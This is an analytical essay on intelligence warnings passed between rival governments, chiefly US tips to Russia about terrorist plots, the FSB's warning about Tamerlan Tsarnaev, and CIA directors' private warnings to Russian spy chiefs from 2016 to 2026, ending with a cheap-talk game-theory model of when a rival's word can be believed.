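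Removing the source from a warning makes it harder for the receiver to act on and to trust. Suppose that American eavesdroppers hear a man in Central Asia tell his cousin in Moscow that he has picked a concert hall to attack. The cousin's telephone number is the most useful thing they have, but passing it on would show the FSB which telephones the Americans can listen to. So the tear line might mention only the hall and the group behind the plot. The FSB could put guards on the doors, but it couldn't arrest the cousin. It also couldn't tell whether the warning came from a clear recording or a third-hand rumour, so it would struggle to decide how long to keep the guards there. And knowing that the Americans had left something out, it might wonder whether they were protecting a source or had some worse reason.

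### Tips that led to arrests

On 15 December 2017, the FSB announced that it had detained seven suspected Islamic State supporters who were planning bombings in St Petersburg. Two days later Vladimir Putin telephoned Donald Trump to thank him, and both governments confirmed that the CIA had warned Russia, as RFE/RL's *Kremlin Says CIA Helped Russia Thwart Terrorist Attacks In St. Petersburg* reported. The Kremlin's summary of the call, *Telephone conversation with U.S. President Donald Trump*, lists Kazan Cathedral among the targets and describes the CIA's information as "enough to locate and detain the criminals". Putin promised that Russian services would pass on anything they learned about threats to Americans.

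Three of the suspects denied the charges and said someone had planted the weapons on them. A military court convicted another suspect, Yevgeny Yefimov, of terrorism and making weapons and sentenced him to five years in prison, according to The Moscow Times' *St. Petersburg Church Bombing Mastermind Sentenced to Five Years* (2018).

Two years later, on 27 December 2019, the FSB detained two Russians, Nikita Semyonov and Georgy Chernyshev, on suspicion of planning attacks in St Petersburg over the New Year holiday. The FSB credited "information from American partners", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia to Keep New Year's Terror Suspects in Custody Until Trial* (2019). The men had recorded a video swearing allegiance to Islamic State, according to Euronews' *Two terrorism suspects jailed in Russia after US tip* (2019). Putin thanked Trump again, this time for information passed "through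 the special services", the Kremlin's wording as quoted by VOA (2019).

Neither government published the tips, and both presidents liked to be seen cooperating, so outsiders can't tell how close either plot came to succeeding. But the tips were almost certainly real, because the White House confirmed them and a Russian security service has little to gain from inventing a story in which it needed the CIA's help.

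In the most recent public case, the American embassy in Moscow posted a warning on 31 October 2026 about a possible attack on the Tsaritsyno museum and park, according to Meduza's *From St. Petersburg to Crocus City Hall* (2026). The FSB confirmed that the United States had warned it, and the complex closed "for technical reasons". No attack took place, and the next day the FSB announced that it had detained a teenager over the threat. The state news agency RIA Novosti reported that the FSB publicly thanked the Americans.

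The FSB said that this tip came from American law enforcement, according to *Russia's security service detains a teenager planning a 'terror attack'* (Kottasová, 2026). It also said that the suspect had neo-Nazi connections and had posted images on TikTok, according to the version of the story carried by KSL, a Utah broadcaster. If the Americans found the threat on social media, the warning would have been unusually easy to give, because they had little to hide and could have told the FSB which account to look at. Still, the case shows that the FSB was receiving American tips and acting on them more than two years after the worst failure of this kind.

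### Boston: a name without a plot

In March 2011, the FSB sent a memorandum to the FBI's representative at the US embassy in Moscow about Tamerlan Tsarnaev, a young man living near Boston, and his mother, Zubeidat. The FSB alleged that both were followers of radical Islam and that Tsarnaev was preparing to travel to Russia to join underground groups there. It was evidently concerned about an attack in Russia. On 15 April 2013, Tsarnaev and his younger brother bombed the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring more than 260.

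The most detailed account of what happened in between is DOJ OIG (2014), the report of a joint investigation by the inspectors general of the Justice Department, the CIA, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence community. They found that the FBI's representative acknowledged the memorandum and forwarded it to Boston, where an agent opened an assessment, the lowest level of inquiry. The agent interviewed Tsarnaev and his parents and searched some databases. He didn't visit Tsarnaev's mosque or talk to his wife or a former girlfriend, and he didn't ask Tsarnaev whether he planned to go to Russia, which was the main thing the FSB had warned about.

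The FBI closed the assessment in June 2011, having found no link to terrorism. The agent's supervisor later said the FSB's information "wasn't enough". The FBI wrote to the FSB in August and again in October to ask for more. The August letter wrongly described Tsarnaev as a former prosecutor in Kyrgyzstan, which probably made a poor impression. The inspectors general found no sign that the FSB answered either letter before the bombing.

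Meanwhile, in September, the FSB sent the CIA substantially the same information. The CIA passed it on in October, and Tsarnaev went onto the terrorist watchlist, although the evidence against him fell short of the usual standard. But the watchlist entries had wrong dates of birth and a variant spelling of his name, so they didn't match the more accurate record that the Boston office had created.

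In January 2012 Tsarnaev flew to Russia, as the FSB had predicted. His booking set off an alert, and a customs officer probably told the FBI agent about it, either in person or on a sticky note, though neither man could remember. In March the Boston record stopped appearing on the screens of officers checking arriving passengers, and when Tsarnaev came back in July, nobody pulled him aside.

FBI officials later disagreed about how much the trip mattered. The agent said he would have done nothing differently if he had known about it. His supervisor said he would probably have reopened the case, and a more senior official in Boston believed that the news would have "changed everything". The inspectors general concluded that the agencies had generally followed their procedures, but that the trip was significant given the FSB's tip and warranted further investigation. They thought it impossible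 to know whether different decisions would have stopped the bombing.

The FSB also withheld some of its information about the brothers until after the attack, according to AP's *Russia withheld intel before Boston attack*. The inspectors general's report has a chapter on material that American agencies obtained or first looked at after the bombing. One heading in that chapter is for communications from January 2011, two months before the FSB's memorandum, but censors removed the text underneath. These may well be conversations that the Russians had intercepted. If so, the FSB probably withheld them to protect its sources and methods, which is also why American agencies write tear lines, and the FBI went without the evidence most likely to have kept the case open.

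### Crocus City Hall: a place without names

On 22 March 2024, four gunmen attacked Crocus City Hall, a concert venue just outside Moscow. They killed at least 144 people and injured 551, according to *Russia Shifts Counter Terrorism into War Propaganda* (Kozioł, 2024). ISIS-K, the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan, claimed responsibility.

The United States had warned Russia about two weeks earlier. John Kirby, a spokesman for the National Security Council, said in a briefing published by the White House (2024) that the Americans passed a written warning to the Russian security services through "established channels" at 11:15 a.m. Moscow time on 7 March. He said it was one of many warnings the United States had sent Russia since September 2023. Very few of those have become public, so the known cases are a small and probably unrepresentative sample.

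The embassy also published an alert telling Americans to avoid large gatherings in Moscow, including concerts, for the next 48 hours. The CIA's Moscow station privately told the Russians that the plot involved ISIS-K, according to *Why Russia's Vast Security Services Fell Short on Deadly Attack* (2024), a New York Times article reposted by MCAC, a Maryland counterterrorism centre. American officials later told The Washington Post that the warning had named Crocus City Hall as a possible target. The New York Times' *U.S. Intelligence Warning to Moscow Named Specific Target of Attack* confirmed this. The officials spoke anonymously and were answering Russian criticism, so they had a motive to stress how much they had shared, but nobody on the Russian side seems to have specifically denied that the warning named the hall.

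The Russians appear to have taken the threat seriously at first. A 15-year-old who worked in the hall's cloakroom said in an interview that managers had warned staff of a possible attack, and that security checks had become stricter and included dogs. One American official told the Post that the warning had also mentioned a plan to attack a synagogue, and the FSB soon announced that it had stopped such an attack in Moscow.

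Accounts differ on when the American tip arrived, so it is unclear whether it led to the synagogue operation. The Post reports that the Russians received the warning the day before the embassy's alert of 7 March, and that the FSB made its announcement a day after receiving it. If the warning arrived on the morning of the 7th, as Kirby's timing implies, the FSB would have had only a few hours to find the plotters, raid them and tell the press, so it was probably already following them. It would then have had two separate reasons to believe that Islamic State was planning something in Moscow.

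On 19 March, Putin told the leadership of the FSB that the Western warnings were "outright blackmail" meant to "intimidate and destabilize our society". By then 12 days had passed and the extra guards may already have gone, though people often cite this speech as the reason that Russia ignored the warning. Interfax's *Putin orders Russian security services step up counter-terrorism operations* reports that at the same meeting he also ordered the FSB to "seriously strengthen anti-terrorist work", although he told it that its most important job was the war in Ukraine. An FSB officer listening could reasonably have concluded that he should worry about terrorism but look for it among Ukrainians.

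Three days later, the gunmen met no significant resistance. Russian media reported that specialised police units took more than an hour to arrive and then waited over 30 minutes before going in, by which time the gunmen had left.

In the Russian account, the Americans sent a warning, but it was too vague to use. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024) reported that TASS described the information as "general" the day after the attack. Alexander Bortnikov, the director of the FSB, said the same the following week, according to Newsweek's *Putin Faces Fresh Embarrassment Over Terror Failure*. On 2 April Naryshkin, the SVR's head, said that the information "did not allow us to fully identify those who committed this terrible crime". He also insisted that Russia had taken appropriate measures in response.

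Kirby and the U.S. Mission to the OSCE's *On the Terrorist Attack at the Crocus City Hall in Moscow* (2024) both maintained that the United States had provided "clear, detailed information". This conflicts less than it seems to with Naryshkin's complaint that Russia could not identify the attackers. The American officials said that they had identified the group and the building, but none claimed to have supplied names. The missing names help explain why the FSB did not arrest the gunmen beforehand, but not why the building was so poorly defended or why the police took so long.

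The Russian government also blamed others. Putin accepted that radical Islamists had carried out the attack, but asked who had ordered it, according to PolitiFact. Russian investigators claimed to have found links to Ukrainian nationalists. DW's *US calls Russia 'manure salesmen' over Moscow attack claims* (2024) reports that Kirby dismissed this claim as nonsense and propaganda, and Russia has not published convincing evidence for it. Some people on social media argued that the United States could only have known about the attack if it was behind it, an accusation that any service risks when it accurately warns a rival.

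American officials suggested that the public alert might have deterred the gunmen from attacking on 8 March. If so, it also made the warning look wrong, because the people guarding a building can't easily distinguish a postponed plot from one that never existed. Some officials told the Post that when the 48 hours passed without an attack, the Russians may have assumed the intelligence was mistaken and relaxed.

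### Kerman: a warning that Iran denies receiving

On 3 January 2024, two suicide bombers in the Iranian city of Kerman attacked a crowd commemorating Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general killed by an American drone four years earlier. They killed 95 people, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2024), and Islamic State claimed the bombing.

CBS News' *Biden administration warned Iran before terror attack that killed over 80* (2024) reported that officials had confirmed the United States privately warned Iran about a week before the Islamic State attack. Other unnamed officials said the warning was early enough, and specific enough about the location, to have helped Iran stop the attack or reduce the number of deaths. Iran denied receiving a warning through its state news agency, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Denies Report Of U.S. Tip-Off Ahead of Deadly Islamic State Attack*.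 An Iranian security source added that "even if" the story were true, the Americans would only have been protecting themselves from Iran's response.

It is hard to learn much from this case because the public evidence consists of conflicting accounts from anonymous Americans and Iranians. The American version is more plausible, since the warning fits a standing policy and CBS's sources said that Iran had received others before. But the American officials never disclosed how they delivered it. Messages between the two governments usually travel through other countries, so this one may have passed through several people before it reached anyone who could close a road or search a crowd. Iran may also have acted on the warning but failed to stop the attack, a possibility that the Iran Times (2024) raised.

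### Why some warnings fail

In the St Petersburg and Tsaritsyno cases, the police ended up with both a suspect and a current threat. In the other cases, as far as the public evidence shows, at least one of these was missing. The FBI had Tsarnaev's name and address but knew of no plot against the United States, and as far as anybody knows there wasn't one yet. In 2024 the Russians knew of a plot and a building but apparently had no names. The Iranians, if the American account is right, also had a location, and nobody has claimed that they had names. A tip that leads to a suspect lets the police end the threat with an arrest, but if they know only the building, they have to guard it for an unknown length of time.

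Too little detail is therefore a good part of the explanation, especially for Boston, where the FBI twice asked for more and got nothing. It is less convincing for Crocus, because the Post later revealed that the Americans had named the hall. A warning that identifies one building in a city of Moscow's size is actionable, even without a date. The terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman suggested that the warning had lacked "actionable" information, in an assessment summarised in Russia Matters' *Russia Analytical Report, March 18-25, 2024* (2024), but he was writing before the Post's report.

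The same summary quotes Anatol Lieven, a Russia specialist at the Quincy Institute in Washington, who saw the attack as a reminder of the "fatal results of mutual distrust". Douglas London, a retired CIA officer, recalled encountering such mistrust when he sent analysts to Moscow during Trump's first term with information about Central Asians who had joined Islamic State. According to *Why Russian intelligence dismissed US warnings of terror threat*, an article reposted by Today in the Markets, the Russians accused the United States of backing the group and handed over a list of "terrorists" who were in fact exiled dissidents.

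But distrust can't be the whole explanation. The FSB accepted American tips in 2017, 2019 and 2026, when relations were also poor, and it seems to have acted on the Crocus warning for at least a few days. Kozioł adds that Iranian intelligence, which Moscow had much less reason to suspect, had also warned Russia that March. Distrust seems to have shaped Putin's public speeches more than the FSB's first response. It may have made the FSB quicker to relax after the 48 hours, although nobody outside the service can show this. In the Boston case, there is little sign that anyone at the FBI ignored the tip because it came from Russians.

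Events inside the receiving state explain more. The tip about Tsarnaev reached the right office within days, but over the next two years it got lost through misspelled names, an expired computer setting and a conversation that nobody wrote down. In Russia, Kozioł argues, the authorities' focus on Ukraine and the West had weakened their ability to find terrorist networks. That would help explain why they did not keep up the extra security at Crocus, and perhaps why the police were so late. Both services responded fairly quickly at first but stopped paying attention before the danger had passed.

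The evidence for this conclusion is uneven. Four American inspectors general reviewed the FBI's emails and databases and published much of what they found. No Russian or Iranian official has published anything comparable, so mistakes inside those services are harder to see. That makes it easier to blame distrust, which politicians express in public.

Some Western commentators want the United States to stop cooperating with Russia on counterterrorism. An article from CEPA, a Washington think tank, uses the Crocus attack to argue that America gains nothing from this cooperation and should end all of it. That may be true of cooperation in general, where the Russians can and do ask for things in return, but it is a weaker argument against warnings. The duty to warn doesn't depend on reciprocity, and the people at a Moscow concert may include Americans. The United States also gave up very little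 by passing on the tip about Tsaritsyno, which may have saved lives.

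## Warnings from CIA chiefs to Russia about its own conduct, 2016–2026

When the CIA tells the FSB about an Islamic State plot, both services want the attack to fail. CIA directors have also contacted the heads of the Russian services to complain about something that Russia itself was doing or seemed about to do, which meant that the person receiving the message worked for the government under suspicion.

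A warning to Russia about its own conduct, unlike a tip about a terrorist plot, concerns something the Russians can find out for themselves. In August 2016, the head of the FSB could find out far more easily than any American whether Russia was meddling in the American election. The only news in such a warning is that the Americans have noticed and what they intend to do about it. It is a threat, and it works only if the Russians believe it and would rather drop their plan than face the consequences. Occasionally a CIA director has instead had to reassure Russia that the United States was not behind some trouble there. Such a denial is hard to make convincing, because the United States would say the same if it were responsible.

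Outsiders can usually tell when a threat has failed, because Russia goes ahead anyway. Success is much harder to identify, because if nothing happens, the threat may have worked, something else may have changed Putin's mind, or he may never have planned to act. Of the contacts between 2016 and 2026, only the 2024 warnings about incendiary parcels give reasonable grounds for saying that Russia changed its behaviour because of what American officials said, and even that claim is tentative.

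### Why presidents send spy chiefs

An American president can threaten Russia privately through an ambassador, the secretary of state or a phone call. One reason to use the CIA director instead is access to the heads of the SVR and the FSB, who report directly to Putin, a former head of the FSB. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, seems to have less influence over decisions about war. The Financial Times reported that he learned of the invasion of Ukraine only hours before it began.

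SVR chief Naryshkin has access to Putin but may have little influence over him. Three days before the invasion, Putin impatiently told him on national television to speak plainly as he stammered through an answer about eastern Ukraine. Naryshkin may be reluctant to bring Putin bad news from the Americans.

Secrecy is another reason, because Putin can't comply with a public ultimatum from the United States without visibly backing down. After a private one, he can drop the plan and say he never had it. But the secrecy has rarely lasted, and journalists found out about two of the meetings while they were still going on.

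A CIA director can also talk to the Russians without appearing to offer them anything. After February 2022, a trip to Moscow by the secretary of state would have looked like the start of peace negotiations, and Ukraine would have wanted to know what Washington was conceding. When the CIA's director met Naryshkin in Turkey later that year, the White House said he was "not conducting negotiations of any kind", which it could not have said convincingly about the secretary of state.

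Most of these contacts therefore used a service-to-service channel to carry a president's message. Some of them also dealt with the services' own business.

### The 2016 election

In July 2016 WikiLeaks published thousands of emails that hackers had stolen from the Democratic National Committee. On 4 August the CIA's director, John Brennan, spoke by telephone with Alexander Bortnikov of the FSB, in a call the two had scheduled to discuss Syria. Brennan described the call to the House Intelligence Committee in May 2017.

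Brennan first complained to Bortnikov about the harassment of American diplomats in Moscow, as he had several times before. The FSB, which Bortnikov headed, was mainly responsible for it. Brennan then told him that if Russia was running a campaign to interfere in the election, it would backfire, outrage American voters of both parties and wreck any early prospect of better relations. Bortnikov denied it and said that Washington always blamed Moscow for such things. When Brennan repeated the warning, Bortnikov denied it again but promised to tell Putin.

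American prosecutors later charged twelve officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, with the hacking. Bortnikov had no authority over them. That would have made the call nearly useless if Brennan had been asking about a missing officer, but it mattered less here because he wanted the threat to reach Putin.

The call didn't stop the campaign. President Obama confronted Putin at a summit in China in September, and the administration publicly blamed Russia on 7 October. The same day, WikiLeaks began publishing emails stolen from the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign. At the end of the month the administration also sent a message over a hotline meant for hacking incidents. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2020 that the Russian activity continued until election day, and that the warnings might or might not have moderated it.

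Russia did not tamper with the vote count, which some former officials find comforting, but the warnings can't be credited with preventing it because nobody has shown that Russia planned to. Brennan's threat was also rather weak, because relations were already bad and a Russian leader who expected them to stay bad under Clinton had little to lose.

### The invasion of Ukraine

By the autumn of 2021, American intelligence agencies had seen Russian troops gathering near Ukraine and learned a good deal about how Russia planned to use them. In early November, President Biden sent William Burns, the CIA's director and a former ambassador to Russia, to Moscow. The Washington Post published a detailed reconstruction of the trip in August 2022, based partly on Burns's recollections.

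Putin was in Sochi during a wave of Covid, so Burns spoke to him by telephone from an adviser's office in the Kremlin. Burns said that the United States knew what Russia was preparing and would impose severe consequences if it invaded. He also left a letter from Biden. Putin repeated his usual complaints about NATO and the Ukrainian leadership but did not deny the plan. Another of Putin's advisers, Nikolai Patrushev, had apparently expected Burns to discuss arranging a summit. Burns left Moscow more worried than when he arrived.

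Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The attempt to deter the invasion had failed, as James Lindsay notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Making Sense of John Ratcliffe’s Trip to Moscow*. Burns later said that Putin thought Ukraine was weak, Europe was distracted and the Russian economy could survive sanctions. If so, Putin could have believed the American intelligence and still thought the invasion was worthwhile, so disbelief doesn't seem to be why the attempt failed.

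Burns made a second complaint on that trip, much closer to the old business of the Gavrilov channel. American diplomats and intelligence officers had been reporting unexplained headaches, dizziness and hearing problems, known as Havana syndrome, and some of their colleagues suspected a Russian weapon. The Washington Post reported that Burns told the leaders of the FSB and the SVR there would be consequences if their people were responsible, but was careful not to say that they were. In March 2023 most American intelligence agencies judged it very unlikely that any foreign adversary had caused the symptoms, although by January 2025 two had become less sure.

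Burns could expect a denial whether or not the Russians were guilty. But he risked little by warning them, because he made the warning conditional and so avoided a flat accusation, which would have been difficult to withdraw.

### Nuclear weapons

Burns met Naryshkin in Ankara on 14 November 2022. The Russian newspaper Kommersant broke the news that day, and the White House confirmed it. A spokesperson said Burns was there to explain the consequences if Russia used nuclear weapons and to raise the cases of Americans in Russian prisons. Washington had told Ukraine about the meeting in advance.

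This warning responded to what Burns, speaking in London in September 2024, called a genuine risk in the autumn of 2022 that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons, smaller ones intended for the battlefield. American officials were most worried about what Putin might do if his army collapsed around Kherson, in southern Ukraine.

Burns found Naryshkin defiant about the war but thought he took the nuclear message seriously. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, but the meeting is unlikely to be the reason. The situation that most alarmed the Americans had passed before the two men met, because Russia had finished withdrawing its troops from Kherson three days earlier, on 11 November, with its army largely intact.

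The Ankara meeting also followed many similar messages. The White House had been warning the Kremlin privately since at least September, and the American and Russian defence ministers had spoken twice in October. China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed the use of nuclear weapons in early November, and Burns thought that Xi's view had made an impression in Moscow. All of this together may well have made Putin more cautious, but it is impossible to tell how much of that caution was due to Burns's conversation with Naryshkin, and perhaps none of it was.

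Less than four weeks after the Ankara meeting, Russia released the American basketball player Brittney Griner in exchange for the arms dealer Viktor Bout. The two governments had been discussing an exchange since the summer, so the meeting may not have led to her release.

### The Wagner mutiny

On 24 June 2023, fighters from the Wagner mercenary company seized the headquarters of Russia's southern military command and drove towards Moscow. Their leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, called off the march that evening. The Americans worried that Putin would suspect the CIA of organising it.

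Burns telephoned Naryshkin the following week to say that the United States had played no part in the mutiny, the Wall Street Journal reported on 30 June. Naryshkin confirmed the call to the state news agency TASS in July. He said it had lasted about an hour, and suggested that the mutiny was a pretext and that they had mainly discussed what to do about Ukraine. The first American accounts had mentioned only the reassurance. Each side had a reason to prefer its own version, since Naryshkin would have liked to show that Washington wanted to bargain over Ukraine, and Washington didn't want the Ukrainians to think so.

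The reassurance was probably true but incomplete. Several American newspapers reported that intelligence officials had seen signs of the mutiny days before it began and had told very few people. A suspicious Russian could take that as a sign of guilt, as some people did with the warning about Crocus City Hall.

Russia did not retaliate against the United States for the mutiny, but there is no evidence that the call changed anything. The American ambassador had given the Russians the same assurance, and Biden gave it on television. Putin also had a good reason not to accuse the CIA, because he would have had to admit that it had nearly brought a rebel army to Moscow. The call was still sensible and took little effort.

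### Parcels that caught fire

In July 2024, parcels with incendiary devices hidden inside caught fire at DHL depots in Leipzig and Birmingham, and another caught fire near Warsaw. All had been posted from Lithuania. The head of Germany's domestic intelligence service later told parliament that the Leipzig parcel would have ignited in the air if its onward flight had not been late.

In January 2025, The New York Times described the American response. American intelligence had learned that senior GRU officers were discussing the fires as a trial run, apparently for targeting cargo flights to the United States and Canada. The White House didn't know whether Putin had ordered the campaign or even knew about it. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called Putin's foreign policy adviser, while Burns called Naryshkin and Bortnikov. Sullivan and Burns said that the United States would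 hold Russia responsible if the campaign caused mass casualties.

No parcel is known to have caught fire on a flight to North America afterwards, and American officials thought the message had got through. The evidence that the warning worked is better here than in the other cases, because the Americans had information from inside the GRU about a specific plan, and the next step in that plan did not happen. If they could still see what the GRU was doing after the calls, they were also well placed to judge whether it had stopped.

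There is also a plausible reason why a warning would work here. Putin might not have known that his military intelligence service was close to bringing down an airliner. If so, he would for once have learned something from a warning, and he could end the danger with an order. Russia would also have given up very little by complying. Destroying a cargo plane would have gained it almost nothing and might have started a war, whereas Putin considered control of Ukraine worth a war.

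The American warnings probably helped interrupt the campaign, but they weren't the only thing that changed. Police in Poland and Lithuania arrested suspects, and the United States tightened its air cargo rules. Either could have interrupted the campaign without any decision in Moscow. Sullivan and Burns both delivered the message, so nobody can say whether the spy chiefs' calls mattered more than the call between the two advisers.

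### Reopening contact in 2025

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and appointed John Ratcliffe to run the CIA. On 11 March, Ratcliffe and Naryshkin spoke by telephone and agreed to stay in regular contact. According to the SVR, they also discussed cooperation and how to reduce confrontation between the two countries. The CIA said little about the call, so it is unclear whether Ratcliffe complained about anything.

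A month later, Russia and the United States exchanged two prisoners at the airport in Abu Dhabi, with Ratcliffe present. Such deals depend on contact between the services, so the call may have helped prepare this one, although neither side has said it did.

### Ratcliffe's visit to Moscow, August 2026

On the morning of 25 August 2026, Ratcliffe landed at Vnukovo airport in Moscow on an American military transport plane. It was the first trip to Russia by the head of an American intelligence agency since the full-scale invasion (Meduza, 2026). The plane had come from an air base near Washington by way of Riga, where it landed two days earlier. Anyone could follow it on a flight-tracking website, but journalists spent hours trying to find out who was on board. Ratcliffe stayed for about eight hours.

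Ukrainian officials seem to have known more about Ratcliffe's trip to Moscow than many people in Washington did. The United States had asked Ukraine not to attack Moscow, St Petersburg or northern Russia during the visit, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *CIA director says he traveled to Moscow to give Putin clearer picture*. Ratcliffe had talked to Ukrainian officials beforehand, according to the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva's summary of a New York Times story. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that many White House officials had not heard about the trip.

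Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov at first said that he had no information about the aircraft and that no meetings with American officials were scheduled that week. By the next day he was describing "contacts between security services", and he told TASS that no contact with Putin had been scheduled, according to Meduza's *CIA director visited Moscow for ‘contacts between security services,’ Kremlin spokesperson says* (2026). Some headlines, including the Associated Press' *CIA director visits Putin in Moscow* (2026), say that Ratcliffe met Putin, but nobody has described such a meeting and the Kremlin denies that it took place.

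Naryshkin confirmed that he had met Ratcliffe, calling it a "standard working format" and saying there was "nothing special about it", according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Spy Chief Says Meeting With CIA Director Was ‘Nothing Special’* (2026). The New York Times reported a separate meeting with Bortnikov, which neither government had announced. Trump called the trip "sort of semi-routine", but an expert on the Russian services told the Associated Press that such visits do not happen every year. Trump also said "something may come out of it", according to CNA's *Kremlin says US spy chief met with Russian counterparts during Moscow visit* (2026).

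#### What he went to say

Within a week, journalists had published at least five explanations, nearly all from unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal and Politico reported a warning about the Baltic states, according to Meduza's *Politico, WSJ* (2026). CBS News reported the same in *CIA Director John Ratcliffe warned Russia not to attack NATO*. A New York Times article, republished by The Irish Times as *CIA director gives bleak assessment of Russia’s war in Ukraine* (2026), described a push for peace. The Russian investigative outlet Agentstvo heard much the same from a source close to the Kremlin, according to Meduza's *Agenstvo* (2026). NBC and Axios also reported a request about Iran and a proposal for a summit.

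| What Ratcliffe reportedly said | Who reported it | Public confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Do not attack NATO members, especially Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Wall Street Journal, Politico, CBS News | None |
| Stop helping Iran in its war with the United States | Politico, NBC | None |
| The Iran war has not left America too weak to act, and a major escalation in Ukraine would push Trump towards Kyiv | Washington Post | None |
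| Russia's position is getting worse, so make peace now | New York Times, Agentstvo | Ratcliffe confirmed the gloomy assessment in December |
| Trump, Putin and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, should meet | Axios | None |

The Washington Post's and Agentstvo's accounts can both be true. According to the Post, the Kremlin believed that the Iran war had left the United States "exhausted and unable to intervene" in Ukraine, and Ratcliffe went to correct that belief. According to Agentstvo, he told the Russians that their army and economy were deteriorating and that they would get a better deal now than later. In both accounts, he was arguing against waiting for the other side to weaken. He had at least two meetings to make these arguments, and people who heard about different meetings would remember different parts.

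However, the first version only requires Putin to refrain from escalating, while the second requires him to make peace on terms he had been refusing. Success would be obvious in the second case but could go unnoticed in the first.

Ratcliffe gave his own reason for the trip on 5 December, at the security forum in California. He said that Putin had been getting "rosier assessments" of the war than American intelligence supported, and that he had gone to Russia to give him a clearer picture, according to Reuters' *Russia unlikely to weigh deal to end Ukraine war until spring* (2026). He described the war as virtually a stalemate. The Russian state news site Vesti.ru also quotes him as saying that it seemed important for Putin to understand what the CIA's director was telling the American president. Ratcliffe seems to have been hinting that Putin should not count on persuading Trump that a Russian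 victory was inevitable.

This is the only explanation from a named source, and it fits the New York Times and Agentstvo reports best, but it doesn't rule out the others. Ratcliffe was choosing what to tell an audience, and a warning about the Baltic states would have been more delicate to confirm, particularly as Trump had dismissed the idea that Putin was planning to test NATO. It was also safer for Ratcliffe to say he had gone to deliver an assessment, which he had certainly done, than to say he had gone to change Putin's mind.

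Stephen Sestanovich, a former American ambassador-at-large for the former Soviet states, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the trip may have been aimed less at Moscow than at Congress and the European allies. The Senate had passed a bill to increase sanctions on Russia, which Trump did not much like, and the Baltic governments were afraid of an attack. In Sestanovich's view, sending the CIA's director to Moscow would make Trump look tough on Putin. The use of a huge military plane that appeared on a public flight tracker suggests that the trip was not meant to be secret. But if Trump wanted credit for threatening Russia, it is hard to see why he would call the visit "semi-routine".

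#### The reply and what followed

Neither government has published a reply. Agentstvo's source claimed that Putin had cleared time to see Ratcliffe, then cancelled when he heard what Ratcliffe was saying. The same source complained that Ratcliffe had talked as if Zelensky were already on a hill in Moscow watching the Kremlin through binoculars. If this account is right, Russia fairly clearly rejected the message, but it comes from one anonymous source and is hard to reconcile with Peskov's statement that contact with Putin was never scheduled.

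Ratcliffe thought that Putin was getting over-optimistic reports about the war. The SVR and the FSB both report to Putin on Ukraine, and may well have written some of them. If Ratcliffe did not meet Putin, he had to rely on the heads of those same services to pass on the correction. Peskov said that Putin had been briefed on the talks, according to Sputnik's *Russian Foreign Intel Head Calls His Contacts With CIA Leadership Good* (2026), but he did not say how much of the bad news the briefing included.

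Russia fired more missiles and drones at Ukraine after the visit, and Putin still hoped to force Kyiv to give up territory, according to Halyna Shpodareva (2026), who summarized Washington Post reporting for the Ukrainian site Glavnoe. wPolityce.pl's *Taki miał być efekt?* (2026), a Polish account of the same reporting, adds that Ratcliffe concluded that he had delivered his message without changing Russia's attitude, and that Putin had taken the visit as a sign of weakness. The Economist also thought Putin probably saw the visit that way, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Putin saw CIA director's Moscow visit as U.S. weakness*.

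The evidence doesn't show that the visit made things worse. Russia had other reasons to increase its attacks, including Britain's decision that August to share cruise missile technology with Ukraine, and a bombing campaign of that size takes time to prepare. Claims about what Putin thought of the visit rest on one unnamed source and a magazine's judgment. It is clearer that the visit didn't produce the settlement Ratcliffe was asking for. The two sides held another round of talks in November, but in early December Secretary of State Marco Rubio told NATO ministers that Russia was not serious about them, people familiar with his remarks told Reuters. Ratcliffe did not expect Putin to consider a diplomatic end to the war before spring.

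If he did ask Russia to stop helping Iran, that request seems to have failed too. A week after the visit, Putin met the Iranian president and repeated his support. It is too early to judge the warning about the Baltic states. Russia had not attacked them by early December, but American intelligence had thought it might attack at some point in the next few years, so three months without an attack would be expected even without a warning.

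The two services kept talking. On 9 September Naryshkin said that a return visit to the United States was possible, according to a headline on Vesti.ru. When asked on 30 September about his contacts with the CIA's leadership, he said, "They are good." By early December neither side had announced another meeting.

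## When a rival service's word can be believed

When the CIA asked the KGB in 1976 whether it had played any part in Richard Welch's murder, the senior Soviet officer got angry. In 2016 John Brennan warned the FSB about interfering in the American election, and Alexander Bortnikov denied that Russia was doing it. The KGB was almost certainly innocent and Russia was guilty, but the Americans couldn't have worked that out from the two reactions. A private denial carries no risk, so a guilty service can make one as easily as an innocent one. A public denial at least leaves a record that journalists and political opponents can use later.

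### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and it commits nobody to anything. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much such talk can convey. A sender who knows something the receiver doesn't sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The receiver knows what the sender wants and allows for it. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender divides the possibilities into ranges and reveals only which range the truth lies in.

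Suppose the FSB knows how dangerous a suspect in Boston is, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the FBI considers every value equally likely. The FSB wants the FBI to respond 10 points more strongly than the FBI would if it knew the truth, perhaps because the suspect is also an enemy of Russia. Each side's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between the response it wants and the one it gets. The FBI could not trust an exact figure, because the FSB would inflate it, the FBI would subtract the inflation, and the FSB would inflate it further.

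But the FSB can credibly say whether the danger is above or below 30. The FBI will assume the middle of the range it hears, so it will respond at 65 if told "above" and 15 if told "below". If the danger is exactly 30, the FSB wants a response of 40, which is equally far from both. It prefers the weaker response when the danger is below 30 and the stronger one when the danger is above 30, so it has no reason to lie. If the FSB wanted the FBI to overreact by 25 points or more, no dividing line would exist and the FBI would learn nothing.

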